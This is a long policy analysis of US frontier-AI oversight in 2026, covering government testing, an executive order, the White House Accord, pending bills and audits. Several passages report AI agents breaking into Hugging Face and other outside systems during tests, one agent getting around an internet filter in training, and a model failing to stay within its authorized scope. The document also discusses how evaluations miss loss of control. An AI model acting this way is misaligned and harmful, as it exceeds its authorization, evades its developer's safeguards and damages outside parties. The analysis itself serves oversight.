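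CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission to test the model because the company had published the weights, which anyone can download and run. Open weights also make the 94% figure less informative, since a criminal who has them can often remove the safeguards anyway. For catastrophic risk, what the model can do without safeguards matters more.

The public may not see many more such results. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Some secrecy is reasonable, because criminals could learn from a detailed report which model to use and how. But the center could publish scores without the methods, much as the government publishes car crash-test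 results.

NIST has since started a separate program, AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Unpublished test questions have an advantage because developers can't train their models on the answers.

### When the results are bad

CAISI cannot order a developer to fix or withhold a model. NIST says only that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements". A developer has good reasons to cooperate, including its reputation and the prospect of lawsuits, but must weigh them against the disadvantage of letting a competitor release first.

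The government also has other powers, including export controls. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used them to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Anthropic couldn't easily separate foreign users from American ones, so in practice the order cut off access for everyone. A security vulnerability prompted the decision, and Bullock writes that the government was apparently caught by surprise.

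CAISI then helped repair the damage. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, but the pressure on the Commerce Department to help reopen access came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Anthropic worked with the government to strengthen the models' security, then put them back on the market.

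A developer that gives the government a model to test therefore can't be sure a bad result will lead only to advice. Bullock objects that export controls were not designed for frontier models and that Anthropic got no due process. A company that fears the same treatment could test more carefully or show the government less.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

NIST also writes guidance. The AI Risk Management Framework, its best-known AI document, was released in January 2023 and advises organizations on how to find, measure and manage the risks of AI systems. The framework is voluntary, but others can make it hard for an organization to refuse such a standard.

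The government can make a voluntary standard binding on its suppliers by writing it into their contracts. The Pentagon does this with a NIST cybersecurity standard for defense contractors that handle certain sensitive information. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI has partnered with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, to develop ways of evaluating AI systems. Frontier AI developers could similarly be required to pass CAISI's tests before selling to federal agencies.

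This would not directly affect a developer that didn't sell to the government. Officials can also use their buying power to press a developer to weaken a safeguard. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. Tom's Hardware reports that a federal judge later called the move "Orwellian".

Private customers have similar leverage. A hospital can require its AI supplier to follow a NIST standard, and an insurer can make compliance a condition of coverage. If the supplier breaks its promise, the hospital can sue for breach of contract, but people outside the contract usually can't. Such contracts are therefore poor protection against catastrophes that would mostly harm outsiders.

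Courts can give a voluntary standard force in negligence cases, where the question is whether a company took reasonable care. *What's In A Name?* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, says of the White House accord of September 2026 that voluntary commitments can over time shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them. A jury could treat a NIST standard the same way. Developers could also defend themselves with a weak standard by arguing that they did everything the government recommended. Judges don't have to accept that argument. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for sailing without working radios, although few tugs carried them at the time.

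A voluntary standard gains legal effect most directly when a statute refers to it. Texas's 2025 AI law, for example, gives some protection from liability to companies that substantially comply with NIST's guidance on generative AI. The FRONTIER Act would use standards more loosely, by requiring a large developer to describe in its safety framework how it applies widely accepted ones. If NIST published a good standard for testing biological capabilities, a developer that ignored it would at least be expected to explain why.

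All of these routes depend on NIST writing something specific. A judge or contracting officer can enforce "test every model for these five capabilities before release" much more easily than "measure risks appropriately".

### The order of June 2, 2026

Trump created a second channel for testing with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency specializing in codes and hacking. The Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, share the lead, while the Commerce Department, through NIST, is only consulted.

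The agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to do two things. They had to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced hacking capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered;
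- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, which get early access so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order ties the 30-day period to the model's release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe it as a review before public release. A developer might give the government access on March 1, release the model to some banks and power companies on March 31 so they can repair weaknesses it finds, and open it to the public in May. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered five days of access would still be within the framework.

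The order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer applies only to the section of the order that creates the review. Congress could still pass a licensing law. The executive branch also kept its existing powers, and the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic ten days after the order.

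Measuring only hacking ability is a serious limitation, because a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping people produce a pathogen would fall below the threshold. CAISI could still examine that model if it had its own agreement with the developer. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a broader shift from AI safety, such as making models act in line with human values, toward security against threats like cyberattacks.

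It also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The order came with no new money. Collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems could also create an attractive target for hackers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch its mistakes. The federation proposes using federally funded research centers, such as those run by MITRE and MIT, as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. Using them would take time, however, and the review lasts only 30 days. The federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, which would cost very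 little and make it harder to hand out early access as a favor.

### A framework the public cannot read

The administration finished the framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration chose to keep it private. The order classified the benchmarking process but not the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out.

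On August 4, officials went through the AI model evaluation framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Companies that weren't invited did not learn what it contained. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

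Most of what is known comes from people who were briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but clearly defines neither condition. A model under review would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the planned release version, which makes the results more accurate but leaves less time to fix problems.

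The framework leaves out open models such as DeepSeek's. Foreign developers would be unlikely to volunteer theirs for testing, and many American open models are less capable than the leading closed ones. Still, testing before release matters more for open models, because a developer that discovers a danger later can shut off access to a closed model but can't recall weights that people have copied.

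Foreign open models already pose a considerable risk. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models and these models can differ in behavior and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. CAISI can test such models after release, as it did with DeepSeek's, but the August framework does nothing to get them tested earlier.

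The government had already examined some models before the framework was ready. It worked closely with OpenAI before the July release of GPT-5.6, and Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. The framework may make this improvised cooperation routine. But CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* notes that the government gained no authority to delay or prevent a release, and that outsiders don't know what would happen after an alarming result. If a developer released a dangerous model, the public couldn't tell whether it had skipped the review or gone through it and ignored the findings.

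### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. If the count began with the announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027, a month into the new Congress.

At its first meeting, the group asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and the control of models and accountability for them. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) adds that Clayton described a "protocol and path" for carrying out the voluntary White House accord. These three areas of risk cover most of what the FRONTIER Act counts as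 catastrophic risk and are broader than the June order's benchmark.

The Super Intelligence Force could recommend binding rules. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its reported charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI labs to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards. The force's report to Trump must also cover standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation.

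But the group cannot itself compel companies to do anything. For a recommended reporting duty to become binding, Congress would have to enact it or an agency would have to find existing authority for it. Clayton has said he expects AI governance to develop through dialogue. Representatives Trahan and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, were both skeptical. Trahan objected that the effort lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress.

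### Mandatory review by the NSA

Gottheimer has proposed a binding alternative, the American AI Security Act, which he introduced with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, on November 10, 2026. The bill would require an NSA review before a covered model's release. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the regulations with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.

A developer would have to give the NSA access to the model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, and do so again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to complete its review, and could extend that by another 30. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the agency's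 recommendations.

If a developer submitted a model on January 4, 2027, the first deadline would be February 3 and the extended one March 5. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. This rule protects companies from endless reviews, which are the main fear about licensing. But it also means a developer could release a dangerous model because the NSA had too few staff to finish the review in time, most likely when several developers submitted models at once. Congress could reduce that risk by funding the reviews adequately, or by allowing one more extension when the NSA has found specific evidence of danger.

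| Arrangement | Who tests | Capabilities examined | Can the developer refuse? | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | CAISI, with other agencies | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical | Yes | The developer decides |
| Order of June 2026 | Several agencies; the NSA decides which models are covered | Advanced cyber, for deciding coverage | Yes | No power to stop release |
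| American AI Security Act | NSA | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological | No | Release generally depends on carrying out NSA recommendations |

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He has a point about clearances, because testing whether a model can help with weapons sometimes requires classified knowledge of how the weapons work. But MeriTalk's list of what the NSA would examine does not include loss of control. A review designed around weapons could miss a model that gives terrorists no unusual help but evades its developer's control.

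A company's internal use of a model is another possible gap. The review takes place before a release or deployment, so it would have to come before internal use only if the regulations counted that use as deployment. Otherwise, the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test, would have happened before any review was due.

### Which official should run a federal system

GAAIA would have built its federal system around CAISI. The center exists by administrative decision, so an administration can rename, shrink or close it without asking Congress. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft would have established the center in law within the Commerce Department and authorized $100 million a year for 2027 through 2029. That is ten times its current budget, though Congress would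 still have had to appropriate the money each year.

CAISI could also have charged fees to large developers and to the private assessors it licensed. It could have paid technical experts more than the federal salary scale allows, which matters because it competes with AI companies for staff. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* describes a related program that would have let national laboratories work with companies on tests for autonomous hacking, chemical and biological threats, and other dangers.

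Trahan's summary does not list a requirement for developers to submit their models for government testing. CAISI's tests would have been better funded but still voluntary. CAISI would have gained new powers over other matters, such as receiving incident reports and licensing the private assessors.

Bullock supports giving these powers to a federal agency even if it uses them poorly at first. He argues that if AI becomes a severe national security problem within a few years, the government will need expert regulators, and it can't train them in days or months. But a weak agency could reassure people without protecting them. Bullock himself doubts that the Commerce Department would prioritize safety under Lutnick, who has generally been skeptical of such concerns.

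GAAIA would also have moved CAISI out of NIST, which is not a regulator. Developers may be more willing to give a scientific office models without safeguards than to give them to an office that can help get them fined. If CAISI had to both test models and help with enforcement, developers might involve their lawyers as well as their engineers in dealing with it.

The FRONTIER Act would instead give the regulatory powers to a new Under Secretary for AI Security. One advantage is that CAISI could keep testing models by agreement while a different official wrote the rules and received the mandatory reports. An under secretary would also outrank the head of a small center, which would help in disputes with the NSA or the Treasury. However, a new office would start without experienced staff, while CAISI has already run dozens of evaluations. The law would need to let the two offices share findings,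 with clear limits on using voluntary test results to punish a developer.

Neither arrangement would offer the office much protection from political pressure, since the commerce secretary would appoint its head either way. The White House recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Critics worry that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps money from being closer to the president.

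The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues that CAISI has earned credibility with companies and officials through rigorous evaluations, despite underinvestment, and notes that members of both parties have introduced bills to authorize it. A statute would make the center harder to abolish, but it wouldn't have kept Burns in the job. To protect the director, Congress would need to set a fixed term and limit the reasons for dismissal, and a president might still challenge those limits in court. A requirement to send every completed evaluation to the congressional intelligence committees would be easier to defend and would make it much harder to suppress a bad result.

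## How well voluntary promises and testing have worked

Federal law does not require frontier developers to test their models for catastrophic risk, so current policy relies on the companies' promises and on which outsiders they let test their models. AI companies have been making safety promises to the White House since 2023. The public evidence that they kept them is good for promises that took little effort or helped sell a product, but much thinner for promises about security and dealings with the government. In 2026 several companies also weakened pledges to stop work on dangerous models. OpenAI, however, paused training and held back a new model when no law required it.

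### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- test their models for dangerous capabilities;
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- protect unreleased model weights;
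- reward outsiders who find flaws;
- help people identify AI-generated audio and images;
- publish reports on what their models can and can't do;
- do research on risks to society;
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies said they would follow these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. More than three years later, no such federal regulations exist for frontier models.

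*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check on the promises. It divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and scores each of the 16 companies on evidence the company had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' vague wording.

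The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. The average is a little misleading about frontier developers, since many of the other signatories are in different businesses. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten signatories averaged 41%.

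The scores on individual promises are more useful for judging catastrophic risk.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report models' capabilities | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Test for all the kinds of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |

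Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements with the office that became CAISI.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, and 11 of the 16, including Meta, scored zero. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because none of the other five companies met more than two of the three indicators, so the average could not exceed 21%.

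A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. It may guard its model weights well without saying so publicly, and in 2023 the companies promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. But a company can disclose that it has an insider-threat program without explaining how the program works, as Anthropic did.

The study also can't show how much difference the commitments made, since companies might have done many of these things anyway. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor whether companies kept them. They recommend that future commitments be specific, suit each company's role in the industry and come with enough published evidence for outsiders to check them.

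### Independent ratings in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) provides more recent grades. Seven researchers and governance experts rated nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. They used public data and information from the companies, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

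Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top three scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, and cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

The top grades have hardly changed. Fortune (2025) reported that the same three companies received a C+ or a C in the previous edition. In the ranking, however, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

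All nine companies failed on existential safety, which covers preparations for AI at least as capable as humans. The reviewers found some constructive attempts but called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". This part of the index is the most closely related to loss of control, so the result is the most worrying for catastrophic risk.

The institute is not neutral, because it was part of the coalition that asked the Senate for mandatory standards in September. Expert grades are also more subjective than yes-or-no indicators. Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, objected that the index doesn't suit its way of developing them. But Wang and colleagues used a quite different method and also put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the top, so the broad ranking is probably sound.

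The institute hopes that making companies easy to compare will create "reputational pressure" to improve. That pressure can only work on companies that care about their grades. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer the institute's survey.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic made one of the industry's most demanding promises when it pledged in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in a rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

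A serious argument for the change is that if Anthropic stopped while equally capable competitors carried on, the world would have just as many dangerous models, and a company with weaker safeguards might build the best one. Anthropic would also have less money for safety research and less influence over the industry.

But a company with a clear lead gives up relatively little by pausing. The old pledge would have mattered most in a close race, when every developer is tempted to skimp on safety, and Anthropic removed it for that situation. Anthropic was still the top-rated developer five months later, but that ranking is stronger evidence of its competitors' weakness than of the new policy's quality.

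Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or eliminated commitments to pause.

A disclosure law would not necessarily have stopped any of this. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic could have made the same change to its framework and published a justification within 30 days.

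### OpenAI holds back training and a release

OpenAI's conduct in August and September 2026 is better evidence for relying on companies. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) that prepared its latest models for deployment. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026).

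A second pause came in September. On September 20, an agent in a training run got around an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed government websites.

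OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These decisions show that developers don't always put the next product first. A company can find a problem in its own tests and give up a release because of it, as OpenAI did.

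They are weaker evidence that the public can rely on such restraint. OpenAI acted after its agents had broken into another company, when it was under heavy pressure. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that on September 29, the day after news of the shelved release, a California legal nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it probably gave up less by holding back the next version than it would have by holding back its only advanced model.

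OpenAI also chose when to stop, what the pause covered and what would justify starting again. It could have made the opposite choice about GPT-6.1 Astra without breaking any federal rule on frontier safety. If it had, outsiders would have found it hard to tell that the test results were bad.

### The White House Accord

President Trump responded to the summer's incidents with a new voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and six technology executives signed on September 29, 2026. The executives were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of five other companies: Elon Musk (xAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) and Sundar Pichai (Google). Microsoft and Amazon, which both made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

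The document is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, under which each company should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (how well its behavior matches what its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
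2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

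The accord's external audits and board committees go beyond the 2023 commitments, which had neither. A safety team that reports to an independent committee should find it easier to delay a release than one that answers only to the executive who wants to sell the product. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

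No statute, regulation or executive order backs the accord, and it sets no penalties. A former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign deals for security risks, examines the wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers, and they use "will" only for their regular meetings. Government lawyers would strike "believe" and "should" from a security agreement, the negotiator writes, because nobody can prove that a company has broken such a promise.

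The signatories end by saying they are "committed to doing this", so the accord is a little firmer than that criticism implies. If one of them falsely claimed to have an external auditor, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to pursue it for deceiving the public. The agency would have a much harder case against a company that hired an auditor and asked it to check very little.

The accord names no common auditor and sets no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Governance expert Luiza Jarovsky, quoted in Nautilus, objects that it leaves "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, argues that the companies remain free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

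The other main gap is that companies don't have to publish their audit results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes. Suppose an auditor found that a model had escaped its test environment three times. The auditor would tell the board committee, which should make sure the company fixed the problem. If the committee accepted a poor fix, the company could release the model without the government or the public learning of the escapes.

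### Deadlines for the signatories

At first, no one in government was clearly responsible for following up on the accord. Trump's October 4 announcement of his Super Intelligence Force did not give the group a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* The group, led by Jay Clayton, took up the accord at its first meeting.

The first dates came on December 3, when administration officials met the six companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, gives the schedule that the White House announced:

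- **By December 31, 2026**, each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces a process for putting its internal controls in place.
- **By January 31, 2027**, each company has minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim to" have its board committee review compliance.

These dates are an improvement, because outsiders can at least ask on January 1 whether each company has hired an auditor and who it is. But the deadlines are in an awkward order, because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards and may start with no settled standards to audit against. A board committee that met in mid-January could also be reviewing compliance with standards its company hadn't finished.

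The standards are also internal, so six companies could adopt six different sets. A company with demanding standards might get worse audit results than one with easy standards, even if its models were safer.

### Costly tests and competitors

Critics in Congress object that companies can leave a voluntary system. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing can't replace national security oversight, MeriTalk reported in November. Representative Sara Jacobs wants a law under which safety "never depends on a company's promise", her office said in a statement.

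CAISI's new agreements of May 2026 suggest that developers have so far been more inclined to join government testing than to leave it. But the tests seldom force developers to make expensive decisions, because developers choose what to do about the results. The pledges to pause would have forced such a decision, and four of the leading companies weakened them. This suggests that developers are more likely to ignore an inconvenient result than to refuse a test.

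A related argument is that companies lose sales to competitors if they take longer to test. If two companies each had a new model ready and both spent an extra month on testing, neither would lose customers to the other. If only one waited, it might lose $1 billion in sales. Each company might therefore release its model immediately, even if it would prefer that both wait, because it can't be sure the other will. A law that bound both companies would remove this fear.

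Some of the companies make this argument themselves. In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down until safeguards caught up, and said the most effective way to do this was to regulate every American frontier developer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed about slowing down. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of generative AI, complained that the accord they signed up to two weeks later didn't mention it.

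Companies that try to solve the problem by agreement face antitrust risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The law firm warns that the regular meetings promised in the accord may raise similar concerns. A statutory testing period would be legally safer, since each company would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its rivals.

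An American law would not bind Chinese developers, which is the administration's main worry. In May 2026 Trump canceled the signing of an earlier version of his June order on model reviews because he feared it would get in the way of America's lead, according to Fortune (2026). Voluntary restraint raises the same concern, since OpenAI's pauses gave foreign competitors time to catch up, just as a mandatory pause would have.

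### Missing measurements

A test result is only useful if people know what counts as dangerous. In a criticism of OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology argues that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, or even the more familiar cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear capabilities. Under the proposal, CAISI would test models before release and develop the missing methods with the companies.

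The institute worries about this arrangement because a body that keeps updating its own standards is open to influence from whoever knows the most about the technology, which at present is usually the developer. A company could benefit without lying, since its engineers could sincerely recommend the tests they already use, which their model passes.

The institute accepts that working with the companies would be quicker, because the government lacks access to the models, the latest methods and enough skilled staff. But it regards these gaps as a choice, since the government could acquire all three and run the tests itself. The institute thinks this might be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors, given that there are only about five frontier laboratories.

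The objection that loss of control can't be measured applies to mandatory testing as much as to voluntary testing, because a law ordering companies to measure it won't help much if nobody can. But when testing is voluntary, a company can use the uncertainty to choose a test that makes its model look safe and report that the model passed. Officials in a mandatory system could require several tests and publish how much the results differed.

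### Tests that miss loss of control

Government tests concentrate on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons. The evaluators usually ask a model to do something dangerous and see how far it gets. Loss of control is a different problem, because the model does something nobody asked for.

The Hugging Face attack, for example, happened during an evaluation. PYMNTS reports that after OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside systems in tests over the summer, some of the targeted organizations never noticed. Evaluators could miss such behavior too if they look only at a model's score on the assigned task. To detect it, they have to monitor everything the model does, preferably over long tasks and with the same tools it will have after release.

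Voluntary promises have covered this risk on paper. In 2023 the companies agreed to test for a model's control of autonomous systems, along with weapons, cyber and other risks, but only OpenAI and Anthropic published evidence of testing across the whole list. The 2026 accord addresses the risk more directly, because its first layer of controls should prevent models from entering other systems in unintended ways. It is therefore broader than the hacking benchmark in Trump's June order. Whether it helps will depend on how thorough each company's auditor is.

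### The case for voluntary access

The administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, a policy that Vice President JD Vance praised on the day of the accord, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Speed is a good argument for this approach. The accord's signatories are due to have auditors about three months after signing. The July FRONTIER Act, which Congress hasn't enacted, would give developers a year from enactment just to publish their safety frameworks.

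Laws can take years to implement after they pass. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, the definition of which incidents companies must report is still not settled. Voluntary measures are faster, but that is mostly a reason to use them until a law is ready. The 2023 commitments were supposed to cover the period before legislation, and companies have weakened some of their own promises during that period.

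Supporters also argue that cooperation keeps companies sharing their expertise with the government. Companies may share more with officials who can't punish them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and pursue goals other than reducing legal risk. Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has pointed to finance, where regulators developed risk models with the industry.

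His comparison doesn't really support voluntary oversight, because banks and brokers can't decline to deal with their regulators. Experts on both sides cooperate, but regulators can penalize a firm that misleads them. The example suggests that the government can have the legal power to demand information and still learn from the industry.

The third argument is that Congress would write immature testing methods into law. A statute that required developers to pass a particular biology test could be out of date within a year, and companies would keep training models to pass it. This is a good reason to keep test questions and passing scores out of legislation. It only weakly supports leaving access to models voluntary, because a law can require developers to submit their models and let an agency choose the tests.

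The agency would usually have to give public notice and consider comments before changing a binding rule, so it would adapt more slowly than a group of companies meeting in private. The Institute for Security and Technology considers that procedure an advantage because it makes it harder for the companies being tested to shape the rules unnoticed. The institute would also start with transparency rules, since developers' published safety frameworks and California's law already provide templates. Even OpenAI, in the proposal the institute criticizes, wrote that "the world needs more than voluntary commitments".

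## Independent audits, penalties and orders to stop a model

None of the light-touch proposals would require outside audits of frontier developers, fine them for breaking their own safety plans, or give officials new power to stop a dangerous model. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* points out that the White House framework of March 2026 imposes no obligations, and Mondaq's *AI* (2026) notes that Trump's June order on model reviews does not authorize mandatory licensing. The closest thing to a penalty is losing a waiver under the SANDBOX Act.

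GAAIA has mandatory audits and fines. The FRONTIER Act has both and adds a power to stop a model.

### Checking compliance and checking the plan

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. A very large developer would also need an independent verification organization (IVO), a government-licensed private body, to judge whether its framework and practices are good enough. If a company promised a week of easy tests and ran them, it would pass the annual audit, but the IVO could still find the tests inadequate.

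The compliance auditor needs technical expertise but no license, as Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains. The U.S. House text bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to staff, systems and unredacted records, though the developer may require the auditor to read the records on the developer's premises and take no notes.

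The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The bill sets a deadline for hiring the auditor but none for finishing the audit, so a slow audit could leave a violation hidden for a long time.

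An IVO would work more continuously, reporting at least every six months and assessing the developer's internal use of models as well as its public releases. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the company to get the findings softened first. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response to any recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether the response was adequate. If new evidence undermined an earlier favorable finding, the IVO would have to report that within seven days. The Under Secretary for AI Security could also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

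GAAIA would also have required IVO assessments every six months. The director of CAISI would have licensed the assessors, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). But GAAIA's requirement would have covered more companies than the FRONTIER Act's. For example, a developer that earns $1 billion and spends $2 billion on AI each year would have needed an IVO under GAAIA. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would need only the compliance audit, because its three-year totals of $3 billion and $6 billion are too low for the "very large" tier.

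IVO assessments could also take a long time to begin. If the FRONTIER Act became law on July 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by December 28. If the Under Secretary licensed the first available IVO six months later, developers would have until about the end of June 2029 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until the end of that year. The duty to hire an IVO would never begin if nobody obtained a license.

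### Licensing the assessors

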